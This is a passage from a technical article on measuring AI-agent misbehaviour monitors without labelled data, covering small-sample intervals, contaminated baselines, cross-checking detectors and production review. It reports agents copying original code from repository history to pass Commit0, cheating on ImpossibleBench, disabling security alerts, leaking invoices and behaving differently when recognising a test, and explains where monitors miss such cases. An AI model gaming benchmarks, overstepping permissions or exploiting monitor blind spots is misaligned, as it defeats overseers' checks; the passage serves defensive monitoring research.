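| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.155 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.774 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Two of these values come from studies of agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found correlations from 0.082 to 0.155 among coding-agent sessions in the same software repository, depending on the behaviour measured. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774. Neither study measured alarms, so these values only indicate what is plausible. A test with no alarms can't supply the right value either, because its outcomes don't vary. The tester's best option is probably to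 calculate the correlation from the suspicion scores, which vary even when none crosses the threshold.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, cites work showing that accounting for repeated runs can more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to dividing the sample size by nine.

Testers with a fixed number of runs should therefore prefer new tasks to more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average as B/n + W/(nT), where n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs of each task, B is the variance between tasks, and W is the variance between runs of one task. Extra runs of each task shrink only the second term. For 400 runs in total, and B five times as large as W, they calculate that running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

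### Twelve out of twelve

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, November 2026) is a good model for reporting small tests. It describes a detector for "shadow" agents, which employees run on company computers without approval. The detector looks for the presence of such an agent on a Windows machine, not for misbehaviour, but the statistics are the same. Canale and Soulis tested it on 12 synthetic agents and 9 benign workloads, such as software installations, and ran everything five times.

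The detector found all 12 agents in the majority of runs and flagged none of the benign workloads. Canale and Soulis report a recall of 1.00, with an exact 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.00. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the true recall is r, the chance of finding all 12 agents is r¹². A two-sided interval divides the 5% equally between its two ends, so the lower limit is where r¹² = 0.025, which gives r = 0.74. The same calculation for the benign workloads gives an upper limit of 34% for the false positive rate.

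They also counted each agent once, by its majority outcome. Two of the agents were detected in only three of their five runs, so counting every run separately would have given 56 detections out of 60 and a lower limit of 0.84. The interval would have looked narrower, even though the test would have covered no new kinds of agent.

Repeated runs gave a misleading result for one of those two agents. It connected to its model only intermittently, and because the test followed a fixed schedule, the scans fell at almost the same point in the agent's cycle each time. The detector caught it in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. When Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals instead, the detector reported it 15 times. They concluded that the difference between the user and administrator runs came from the timing of the scans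 rather than the rights.

They also disclose that they used some test cases to repair the tool. An early version wrongly flagged one of the benign workloads, and a later one missed four of the agents. They fixed both faults and then tested on the same cases, so they no longer count those five as held-out. The tool detected all eight remaining agents, for which the lower limit would be 0.63.

### How anyone knows the corpus is clean

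In practice, testers usually call a past session "clean" because nobody complained about it or because the agent completed its task. Both are weak evidence that the agent behaved normally.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, ran into this while collecting records of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. They wanted runs without a serious error at any step. Success alone didn't establish that, because a later agent may repair an earlier mistake, or a lenient grader may accept a poor result. They therefore put each successful run through three filters:

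- The outcome filter compares the final answer strictly with a reference answer.
- The integrity filter rejects any run with a tool error or an empty answer, and any run that hit a limit of its environment.
- The coherence filter has a language model check that each turn still serves the stated sub-goal.

A further audit cut the coding runs from 411 to 361, removing 50 in which the agent responsible for testing the code had never run the tests itself.

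Even the runs that survived are clean only in a narrow sense. Zhang and colleagues define a safe run as a successful one with no step whose correction would have changed the outcome, and they distinguish this from safety in the alignment sense. The accounts agent's session could pass all three filters even though the invoices went to the outside accountant, as long as the dispute was settled, no tool failed and every turn concerned the unpaid bills.

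Strict filtering also makes the corpus tidier than real work. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that raised an alarm on 2.4% of the safe runs in its test set, but those runs contained none of the tool errors that occur in ordinary benign sessions. The false-alarm rate in real use may well be higher.

Sometimes an agent succeeds because it misbehaved. Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a software repository. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that agents could read the repository's history and copy the original code. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A baseline built from its earlier successes would have included the copying as normal behaviour.

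Hidden misbehaviour also distorts the threshold. If 2% of the supposedly clean sessions are in fact bad, and a tester sets the threshold to flag 1% of all those sessions, the ensemble can flag at most half of the bad ones, however good it is. The table shows a less extreme case, assuming that the suspicion scores of benign and misbehaving sessions both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the average misbehaving session scores three standard deviations higher than the average benign one.

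| Hidden misbehaviour in the "clean" corpus | Benign sessions flagged | Misbehaving sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 0.65% | 70% |
| 1% | 0.38% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.09% | 45% |
| 5% | 0.006% | 20% |

The ensemble flags 1% of the corpus in every row, so the tester would report a false positive rate of 1% each time. Analysts would later get fewer false alarms than the reported rate implied, and they might take this as good news.

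The table leaves out a second kind of damage. Detectors that learn from the corpus, such as the rarity score, also learn the misbehaviour in it, so a sequence of calls that occurs in many sessions no longer looks rare.

Reading the flagged sessions before treating them as false alarms removes some of the contamination. In a corpus of 10,000 sessions with 100 flags, this takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes per session. It won't find misbehaviour that scored below the threshold, so somebody would also have to read a random sample. By the rule of three, a reviewer who reads 300 random sessions and finds nothing wrong can rule out contamination above about 1%, provided they would recognise misbehaviour when they saw it. Even 1% contamination lowers recall from 75% to 63% in the table.

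### Quality scores that need no labels

Detectors can also be ranked using only a clean corpus, with two curves that Goix tested for this purpose. Both curves measure how tightly a detector can draw a boundary around normal behaviour.

Suppose the accounts team describes each session by two numbers, tool calls made and records read, each scaled from 0 to 10. The possible sessions then fill a square with an area of 100. For any threshold, a detector divides the square into a normal region and a suspicious one.

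The mass-volume curve plots the volume of the smallest normal region that contains a given share of the sessions. If detector A's region for 90% of the sessions has a volume of 20 and detector B's has a volume of 35, A is better at that point. Goix takes the area under this curve for shares between 90% and 99.9%, and a smaller area is better.

The excess-mass curve penalises large normal regions. Its value at penalty t is the share of sessions inside the normal region minus t times the region's area, using whichever threshold gives the highest result. Higher values are better. At a penalty of 0.01, the regions just described would score 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for A and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 for B.

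The evaluator estimates the area by scattering random points over the space and counting how many the detector classifies as normal. This stops working when there are many features, so Goix draws five features at random, computes the score on those alone, repeats this 50 times and averages the results.

Goix compared three standard algorithms on 12 labelled datasets, using two scores computed without the labels, excess-mass and mass-volume. Two conventional measures that use labels agreed on the better algorithm in 33 of the 36 pairwise comparisons. The excess-mass score picked the same algorithm in 27 of those 33 (82%) and the mass-volume score in 25 (76%). When the training data contained anomalies, the excess-mass figure fell to 77%. These results are much better than chance, but a builder who relied on either score would choose the worse of two detectors about one time in five.

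One failure was on a dataset called wilt, where the excess-mass score ranked the three algorithms in exactly the reverse of their order by AUC. Goix suggests that the anomalies there may lie close to the normal data instead of far out in the tail. The same may often be true of misbehaving agents, since an agent that misuses a permitted tool at an ordinary volume behaves much like a normal one.

Both curves give their best possible score to a detector that ranks sessions exactly by how common they are, regardless of whether it detects misbehaviour. The data-flow rule from the accounts example ignores how many calls the agent makes and how many records it reads, so it treats the whole square as normal and gets the worst possible mass-volume score. Yet it reacted more strongly than any other detector when the invoices left the company. A builder can use the curves to help choose between two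 versions of the rarity score, but should not use them to decide which detectors belong in the ensemble.

### Datadog's 656 runs

The most encouraging result for this approach comes from Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. According to the abstract of a conference talk, its team made 656 runs with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model and built a baseline from clean runs. The detector used only the number, order and variety of tool calls, with no access to the model's reasoning. On well-defined tasks, it detected misbehaviour with 100% precision.

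The signal failed on vague tasks, presumably because legitimate runs of a vague task already differ so much from one another. 30% of the misaligned runs looked completely normal until the team compared the agents' outputs, so a detector that used only the shape of the tool calls could have caught at most 70% of them. Comparing outputs exposed the rest, but it requires other runs of the same task, which a one-off request like the invoice dispute doesn't have.

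The 100% needs an interval too, but the abstract doesn't give the number of flagged runs needed to calculate one. Even on the generous assumption that all 656 runs were benign and independent and none raised an alarm, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.46%. With a recall of 70% and one bad session in 1,000, precision would be about 13%. The result is promising for repetitive, tightly specified work, but it doesn't show that nearly every alert would be real in ordinary use.

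### Comparing groups of agents

Hodoscope, the tool behind the Commit0 discovery, compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same benchmark, and looks for actions that are much more common in one group. This means that no corpus has to be certified as clean. Zhong and colleagues reason that misbehaviour tends to be unevenly distributed, since one model may have learned a trick that others haven't.

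The tool uses a language model to summarise each action in the trajectories in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why but leaving out project-specific details. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions end up close together, and the tool projects these onto a two-dimensional map. It then estimates each group's density across the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. The tool only shows where one group stands out, so a reviewer reads a few of the actions in those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

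Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer must read, in the order the tool suggests, before finding the first confirmed misbehaviour. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks can be passed only by cheating, and runs in which a model called iQuest-Coder could see the future fixes it was supposed to write.

| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
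|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| iQuest-Coder | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The tool cuts the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading at random. The middle column shows that comparing groups, the tool's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, favouring dense clusters of similar actions within one group did nearly as well.

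The Commit0 finding is the best evidence for the method because nobody knew about the loophole beforehand. Zhong and colleagues noticed a cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 read the repository's history, and the actions they inspected showed it copying the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, five models' scores fell. Four lost only about 12.5 points each, which is probably just two tasks per model, since the scores move in steps of about 6 points. MiniMax-M2.5 lost 31 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

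A language-model reviewer might have missed all this. In a similar case on another benchmark, Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a repository's history, and the model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the issue.

Hodoscope's results can't be converted into recall or a false positive rate, and Zhong and colleagues don't try to do so. In all three tests there was something to find, and in two of them they knew beforehand what it was. A reviewer working through sessions from ordinary use doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and after 50 innocent actions can't tell from the list whether to continue. The method relies on differences between groups, so it is also weaker when every group misbehaves equally often. Misbehaviour that occurs in a single run may not form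 a visible cluster, and the invoice email probably wouldn't.

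## The view that the detectors can be checked against one another

Comparing groups of agents shows a reviewer where to look but gives no error rates. The third substitute for labels is to compare the detectors with one another. Its defenders claim that the detectors' outputs on unlabelled sessions are enough to estimate each detector's recall and false positive rate, and the base rate of misbehaviour. This has been proved for detectors that make mistakes independently, so most of the debate is about detectors whose mistakes are correlated.

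The idea dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for assessing doctors using only the doctors' own judgements of the same patients. For an ensemble, it works like this:

1. Guess each session's label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the base rate and each detector's recall and false positive rate.
3. Use those figures to recalculate how likely each session is to contain misbehaviour, then go back to step 2 with the new probabilities.

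Step 3 gives better detectors more influence. A flag from a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by eight, while a flag from one with 50% recall and a 25% false positive rate only doubles them. The loop ends when the figures stop changing, but it can settle on the wrong figures, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but after a poor first guess the loop can stop at figures that fit better than any similar ones without being the best overall. The same paper gives a way to rank the detectors without a loop. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) extended that method to estimate recall and false positive rates in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*.

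### What the covariance of two detectors contains

Each detector's output is +1 for a flag and −1 for no flag. The covariance of two detectors is the average of the product of their outputs minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they agree more often than expected from their separate flag rates.

The crucial assumption is that the detectors' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. For example, if the rarity score wrongly flags a benign session, the volume check must be no more or less likely to flag that session than any other benign one. Under this assumption, any correlation between two detectors must come from the label.

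Let p be the base rate, and let R and F be a detector's recall and false positive rate. Detector i has an average output of 2R_i − 1 on misbehaving sessions and 2F_i − 1 on benign ones, a difference of 2(R_i − F_i). The label, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of detectors i and j is therefore

p(1 − p) × 2(R_i − F_i) × 2(R_j − F_j) = 4p(1 − p)(R_i − F_i)(R_j − F_j)

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger write this in terms of balanced accuracy, a, which is the average of a detector's recall and the share of benign sessions it does not flag. Since 2a − 1 equals R − F, the covariance is 4p(1 − p)(2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1). A detector that flags at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so its covariance with any other detector is zero.

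### Solving for three detectors

One covariance can't separate two detectors' accuracies, but three detectors have three covariances. Let v_i stand for √(4p(1 − p)) × (2a_i − 1), so that the covariance of detectors 1 and 2 is simply v₁v₂. Then

v₁² = (covariance of 1 and 2) × (covariance of 1 and 3) / (covariance of 2 and 3)

Suppose the three covariances are 0.224, 0.179 and 0.128, in the order of the formula. That gives v₁ = 0.56, and the same calculation gives 0.40 and 0.32 for the other two detectors. These values show, without any labelled sessions, that the first detector is the best of the three.

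The covariances still leave two things undetermined. The first is the sign, because −0.56, −0.40 and −0.32 would produce the same covariances. The usual remedy is to assume that most of the detectors are better than random.

The second is the base rate. If 20% of sessions are bad, √(4p(1 − p)) is 0.8, and R − F for the best detector is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.70. At a base rate of 10% it would be 0.93, and at 50% it would be 0.56. A tester who doesn't already know the base rate can use Jaffe and colleagues' method to calculate it from the three-way covariance, which is the average product of all three outputs after subtracting each detector's mean. Dividing this covariance by v₁v₂v₃ gives (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)), which depends only on p. In the example, the three-way covariance is 0.1075 and the ratio is 1.5, so the base rate is 20%.

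Each detector's recall and false positive rate then follow from how often it flags a session. If the best detector flags 24% of all sessions, its recall is 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 80%, and its false positive rate is 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.70 = 10%.

The method needs at least three detectors. Three detectors give seven measurements (three flag rates, three pairwise covariances and one three-way covariance) for seven unknowns, while two give only three measurements for five unknowns. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) notes this shortfall when deriving the same result for language models that judge agent trajectories. Even with three detectors, the sign problem leaves two complete solutions. The votes in the example would fit equally well if 80% of sessions were bad and the best detector had 10% recall and an 80% false positive rate.

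### When misbehaviour is rare

The example assumed a base rate of 20%. With 2,000 sessions, the sampling noise in each covariance would be about 0.02, which is small enough for a usable estimate, but conditions in ordinary use are much less favourable.

If the base rate is one in 1,000 and each detector has 75% recall and a 15% false positive rate, the factor 4p(1 − p) is about 0.004 and (R − F)² is 0.36, so the covariance is about 0.0014. The formula from Parisi and colleagues puts the sampling noise at 10,000 sessions at about 0.005, more than three times the covariance.

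Those 10,000 sessions include ten bad ones, which raise the number of sessions that two detectors both flag by between three and four, to about 230, but chance alone moves that number by about 13 either way. Reducing the noise to a quarter of the signal would take roughly two million sessions, and the estimates would still be rough because the formula for v₁² combines three noisy covariances.

The problem is much smaller for detectors with fewer false alarms. If the false positive rate were 1% instead of 15%, the covariance would be about 0.0022 and the noise about 0.001, so 100,000 sessions would give a fairly clear signal. The method could therefore work even when misbehaviour is rare, provided that the company had plenty of traffic, the detectors raised very few false alarms, and their errors really were independent.

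### When the detectors share a reaction

More traffic cannot remove the other problem. Suppose that 5% of benign sessions are unusual work, such as a year-end audit or a dispute over old invoices. Each detector fires on half of these sessions and on 13% of the other benign ones. Its overall false positive rate is still about 15%, but the detectors' false alarms now tend to fall on the same sessions. This shared reaction adds

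4 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.50 − 0.13)² = 0.026

to every covariance. That is eighteen times the contribution of the misbehaviour and five times the sampling noise at 10,000 sessions, so the estimate will look solid.

The estimate will also describe unusual work rather than misbehaviour. On enough sessions, the calculation gives a base rate of about 5%, with each detector appearing to catch about 50% of the bad sessions and wrongly flag about 13% of the rest. These figures are correct for unusual work. For misbehaviour, the true base rate is 0.1%, and each detector catches 75% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. The tester can't tell from the votes which of the two the method has found, although tests on matched benign cases might show it. Even if each detector fired only nine percentage points more often on unusual work, this shared reaction would contribute as much covariance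 as the misbehaviour does.

Parisi and colleagues studied a related situation, in which a "cartel" of classifiers predicts a different target from the rest. Their weighted vote withstands a small cartel because the other classifiers still carry most of the weight. Here all the detectors unintentionally share the wrong target, so there are no others to outweigh them.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if the detectors' errors may depend on one another in any way, the votes are compatible with every base rate of misbehaviour from 0 to 1. Any observed pattern of votes could have come from detectors whose votes are unrelated to misbehaviour, and such votes contain no information about how common it is. Adding the mild condition that bad sessions attract at least as many flags as benign ones doesn't help, because these detectors satisfy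 it too.

Chen and colleagues show that outside information can bound the base rate. Suppose an ensemble flags 2% of sessions, and other tests have shown that its recall is at least 50% and its false positive rate at most 1%. The base rate is then at most 0.02 / 0.5 = 4% and at least (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 1%, however dependent the detectors are. But those tests need labels, from planted misbehaviour or human review.

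### How independent real judges are

Dependence is most extreme when one detector duplicates another. Suppose three detectors each have 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the base rate is 20%. If their errors are independent, the covariance between each pair is 0.16, and the method recovers the right figures. Now suppose the second detector is a copy of the first. Their covariance rises to 0.64, and the formula in effect treats their shared output as the truth. It therefore gives both of them 100% recall and no false positives, and makes the third detector appear half as good as it is.

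Language models from different companies tend to make errors on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The correction for repeated runs of a task also applies here, so the nine models count as only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

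All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors may be debatable, since Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. But differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% on a finer breakdown. The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli fitted them using the correct answers.

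*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, which together were worth about 3.5 independent judges overall and 2.9 on a safety dataset. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors, so adding reviewers from other vendors is unlikely to make an ensemble independent. Shared errors also make unanimity hard to interpret. Vote entropy, a common measure of a panel's uncertainty, is zero for every unanimous panel, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that this includes panels that are wrong.

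Kohli's task is very different from reading an agent's tool calls. Ameur and colleagues report figures for a more similar task, from an earlier analysis of three language models that judged web agents. Among trajectories of similar length and the same true outcome, the judges' dependence ranged from 0.41 to 0.70. Two of the judges were built on the same model. In a separate simulation, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the dependence grew to 0.23. Having people label a random 10% of the sessions kept the error below one percentage point at every level of dependence.

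The detectors in an ensemble that mixes rules, statistics and a language model probably have less in common than nine language models do, but nobody seems to have measured how much less for agent misbehaviour. The rarity score and the volume check will both react to a year-end audit, and a reviewer that sees hundreds of unfamiliar calls may well react too.

### Looking for dependence without labels

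Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), who defend the method, accept in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* that a high covariance may come from a shared source. They look for groups of detectors that share one by comparing products of covariances. With four independent detectors, the covariance of 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 should equal the covariance of 1 and 4 times that of 2 and 3, because both products equal v₁v₂v₃v₄. If every covariance is 0.25, both products are 0.0625. If detectors 1 and 2 share a source that raises their covariance to 0.40, the first product becomes 0.10 and the equality fails.

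Adding up such discrepancies over all sets of four gives each pair a dependence score. Jaffe and colleagues then cluster the pairs with high scores into groups and account for these groups when estimating accuracies. Their motivating example was a competition to find mutations in DNA, with more than 100 classifiers and more than 100,000 cases. On one dataset whose answers the organisers had released, the groups they found without labels closely matched the real pattern of dependence.

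This is good evidence that the method can find cliques within a large and varied ensemble. Five detectors provide little information for doing so, and the proof for the simplified case is informative only with more than three groups. If all the detectors respond to one hidden source, the products match perfectly, and the model cannot distinguish that source from the true label. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes a method with a similar limit. The method can remove errors that judges share within a model family if the panel spans at least two families, but the paper leaves errors shared by the whole panel as an open problem.

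Another set of tests comes from algebra. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves the three-detector problem exactly for a finite set of sessions. The solution for the base rate contains a square root. The true base rate is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational solution means that the detectors' errors were correlated in that sample. The test is almost too sensitive to use, because nearly every real sample has some correlation, if only by chance.

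Strong correlations between detectors' errors are easier to notice than weak ones because they can produce impossible estimates, such as a base rate below 0 or an accuracy above 100%. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) rejects any trio of classifiers that produces such estimates. Treating the majority vote as the truth never gives this warning, since its estimates always look reasonable. In experiments on three standard datasets, each classifier in a trio learned from a different set of features, to keep their errors as separate as possible. The estimates from trios that passed the checks were sometimes accurate to within 1%, but even small correlations remained difficult to handle. A builder could use the same design by, for example, letting one detector see only tool names and another only message text.

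Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also conjecture that if all four possible trios of four detectors give the same estimates, the detectors' errors are uncorrelated. The unusual-work case seems to be a counterexample. Every trio would estimate a base rate of 5%, apart from sampling noise and the tiny effect of the real misbehaviour, because the detectors are independent once one knows whether the work was unusual. But their errors about misbehaviour are still correlated. Agreement between trios can show that the detectors are measuring the same thing, but not that it is misbehaviour.

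### What disagreement alone can prove

However dependent the detectors are, their disagreements support a weaker claim, that they cannot all be highly accurate. When two detectors disagree about a session, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 100 of 1,000 sessions, they have made at least 100 mistakes between them. If both were more than 95% accurate, each would have made fewer than 50 mistakes, for a total below 100. At least one of them must therefore have an accuracy of 95% or lower.

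*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this argument. The tester sets a minimum standard, and a program checks every possible tally of right answers for one in which all the judges meet the standard at once. If there is none, the program raises an alarm. Unless the program has errors, there can be no false alarms, but the alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault.

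The paper's own example seems to contain a mistake. GPT-4 and a group of researchers each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for the first chatbot, a win for the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they could not both have been right more than half the time on each of the three kinds of pair, but the published counts allow it. If the correct grades were 6 wins for the first chatbot, 14 for the second and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of them, and the researchers on 4, 14 and 3. The alarm therefore should not have gone off, even though comparison with other people's votes showed that both graders had been right no more than half the time on one kind of pair.

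The main limitation of checking detectors against one another is that two detectors could agree on all 1,000 sessions and be wrong about every one. A more realistic case, when misbehaviour is rare, is two detectors that never flag anything. They agree perfectly, and if one session in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, both are 99.9% accurate even though they miss all of it.

For the same reason, a tester can learn very little about recall from an alarm about overall accuracy. The tester can learn something about false positives by assuming an upper limit on the base rate. Suppose the two detectors disagree on 100 of 1,000 sessions and at most ten of the sessions are bad. At least 90 of the disagreements are then on benign sessions, and in each of these one detector has produced a false positive. At least one detector must therefore have produced 45 or more, so its false positive rate on the benign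 sessions is at least 4.5%. For a deployment that needs a rate below 0.1%, this is a quick way to find out that something is wrong.

However, two detectors can disagree when both are working correctly. In the accounts department, the permission rule checks whether an agent is allowed to use a tool, while the data-flow rule checks where the data goes. If an agent leaks invoices through a permitted tool, only the data-flow rule should flag it. The tester could treat this disagreement as a fault only if they expected each detector to catch every kind of misbehaviour.

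### Redundant and complementary detectors

The same problem affects the covariance method, which can give a well-designed ensemble a low score. Suppose half of all misbehaviour consists of leaks and the other half of permission breaches. One detector catches 90% of the leaks and no breaches, the other catches 90% of the breaches and no leaks, and neither raises false alarms. Together they catch 90% of all misbehaviour. But they never flag the same session, so their covariance is practically zero, and the method implies that at least one of them is no better than random. Two near-copies of a mediocre detector would score much higher. Checking detectors against one another is therefore better suited to ensembles whose members all attempt the same judgement than to those whose members divide up the work, as most builders intend.

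A builder can measure what each detector contributes with a leave-one-out test, which removes each detector in turn and measures the ensemble again. Suppose the accounts department's five detectors, combined by the "any" rule, catch 180 of 200 planted cases. They catch 179 without the volume check and only 140 without the data-flow rule. The volume check may catch 120 cases on its own, but the other detectors catch all but one of them. If each detector has a 1% false positive rate and the false positives are independent, removing the volume check cuts the ensemble's rate from 4.9% to 3.9%, which is probably worth missing one more planted case in 200. These results depend on which cases the tester planted.

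Leave-one-out results can also mislead when two detectors duplicate each other. Each appears useless because the other catches the same sessions, but a builder who removes both at once loses whatever only those two caught. The safe procedure is to remove one and repeat the whole test. Even without labels, a builder can count the sessions that only one detector flags. Each of these is either misbehaviour that the other detectors missed or a false alarm, so they are sensible candidates for a few hours of human review.

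*Less Is More* (Krčmar, Šabanović and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble of eleven anomaly detectors with smaller ensembles on 22 tabular datasets. An ensemble of four detectors that work on different principles outperformed the full ensemble, with an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.450 against 0.434. (This measure averages precision over different levels of recall, and higher is better.) The smaller ensemble took 13.8% as long to train as the full one.

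The result is weaker than it sounds. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.562 across the configurations compared), and the smaller ensemble had a lower F1, 0.293 against 0.311. The team also chose the four detectors by using labels to score all 2,036 possible combinations, on the same datasets it used for the comparison. Someone without labels couldn't have made that choice, and the best of so many combinations will look good partly by luck. One of the four, a standard detector called isolation forest, scored 0.439 on its own. The study does support the more modest conclusion that adding seven detectors to a varied set of four brought no clear benefit on this kind of data.

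Base rates estimated without labels can be far too high. Krčmar and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the ensemble's average scores and took the size of the curve centred on higher scores as the share of anomalies. The estimate was 22% on a dataset with 1.2% anomalies and 40%, the highest value the program allowed, on one with 1.7%.

Agreement may still help a builder choose among detectors. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested several label-free methods for choosing one detector from 297 candidates on each of 39 datasets. The methods that preferred detectors resembling the rest did significantly better than random choice. The best of them reached an average precision of 0.404, compared with 0.342 for random choice. But an isolation forest with arbitrary settings reached 0.399, so training and comparing 297 candidates gave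 almost no improvement. Goix's mass-volume and excess-mass scores, which had looked promising in a test with three algorithms, were no better than random choice in this larger one.

A builder with even a few labels may do better to keep the whole ensemble. In a study of language-model judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using limited labels to calibrate the full panel usually worked better than using them to pick the most accurate judges.

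## The view that only reviewed behaviour from real use counts

The fourth substitute takes the labels for calibrating a panel from ordinary use. People read and judge a sample of real sessions, ideally including some that the ensemble didn't flag. The argument for trusting only this evidence is that live traffic has the right tasks, agents and base rate, all of which a tester who plants misbehaviour has to guess.

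Real use also produces misbehaviour that few testers would think of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent assumed this included monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. In a separate post, OpenAI argues that such "unknown unknowns" arise only under the full range of real-world use.

Another argument is that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that models that strongly tend to reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This surprised the company, since one might expect better behaviour under observation. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test helped to rank them even though it overstated how often they ignored warnings in production.

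OpenAI combines production monitoring with fixed tests and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour, so it doesn't hold the strict version of the view. It uses all three partly because some failures are too rare to appear in routine traffic or too serious to wait for.

### What the flagged sessions can show

Reading the flagged sessions gives an estimate of precision. Snowflake, a data-platform company, did this with 610 sessions from its internal use. Its reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

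| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 unsettled cases were real. If these sessions are typical of the detector's flags, the confirmed share is between about 2.3% and 5.2%, allowing for sampling error.

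These are a vendor's figures for its own detector on its own data, although they are unflattering. Snowflake does not present them as accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The detector mainly targets people who use agents for cyber misuse. In some confirmed cases the agent went beyond the request, but in others a person directed the misuse, so the share of flags that revealed misbehaviour by the agent itself is probably below 3.4%.

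Most of the false alarms found in the review came from defensive security reviews, permission checks, troubleshooting and other legitimate work that involved steps similar to those in an attack. A builder could turn these sessions into matched benign cases for later tests.

### What 3,000 clean reviews can show

Recall also depends on the misbehaviour in the unflagged sessions. If reviewers confirm C flagged sessions, and find m bad ones among n random sessions from the U unflagged ones, then

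estimated recall = C / (C + U × m/n)

Suppose a company runs an ensemble on a million sessions and the ensemble flags 1,000. Reviewers confirm 34 of those, the same share as at Snowflake, and find nothing wrong in a random sample of 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged sessions.

The formula estimates recall at 100%, which is far too optimistic. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions, or about 1,000, could still be bad, so recall could be as low as 34 / 1,034, or about 3%.

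| Unflagged sessions read, none bad | Reading time at 20 minutes each | Missed sessions still plausible | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 hours | 9,900 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 hours | 100 | 25% |
| 88,000 | 29,000 hours | 34 | 50% |

Showing that recall is at least 50% would take about 88,000 reviews that find no misbehaviour, or roughly sixteen working years. To show that it is at least 90%, reviewers would have to read more than half of all the sessions without finding any misbehaviour.

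Finding one bad session in the sample of 3,000 would lower the recall estimate but hardly make it more precise. The company would estimate 333 missed sessions and a recall of 9%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 80%.

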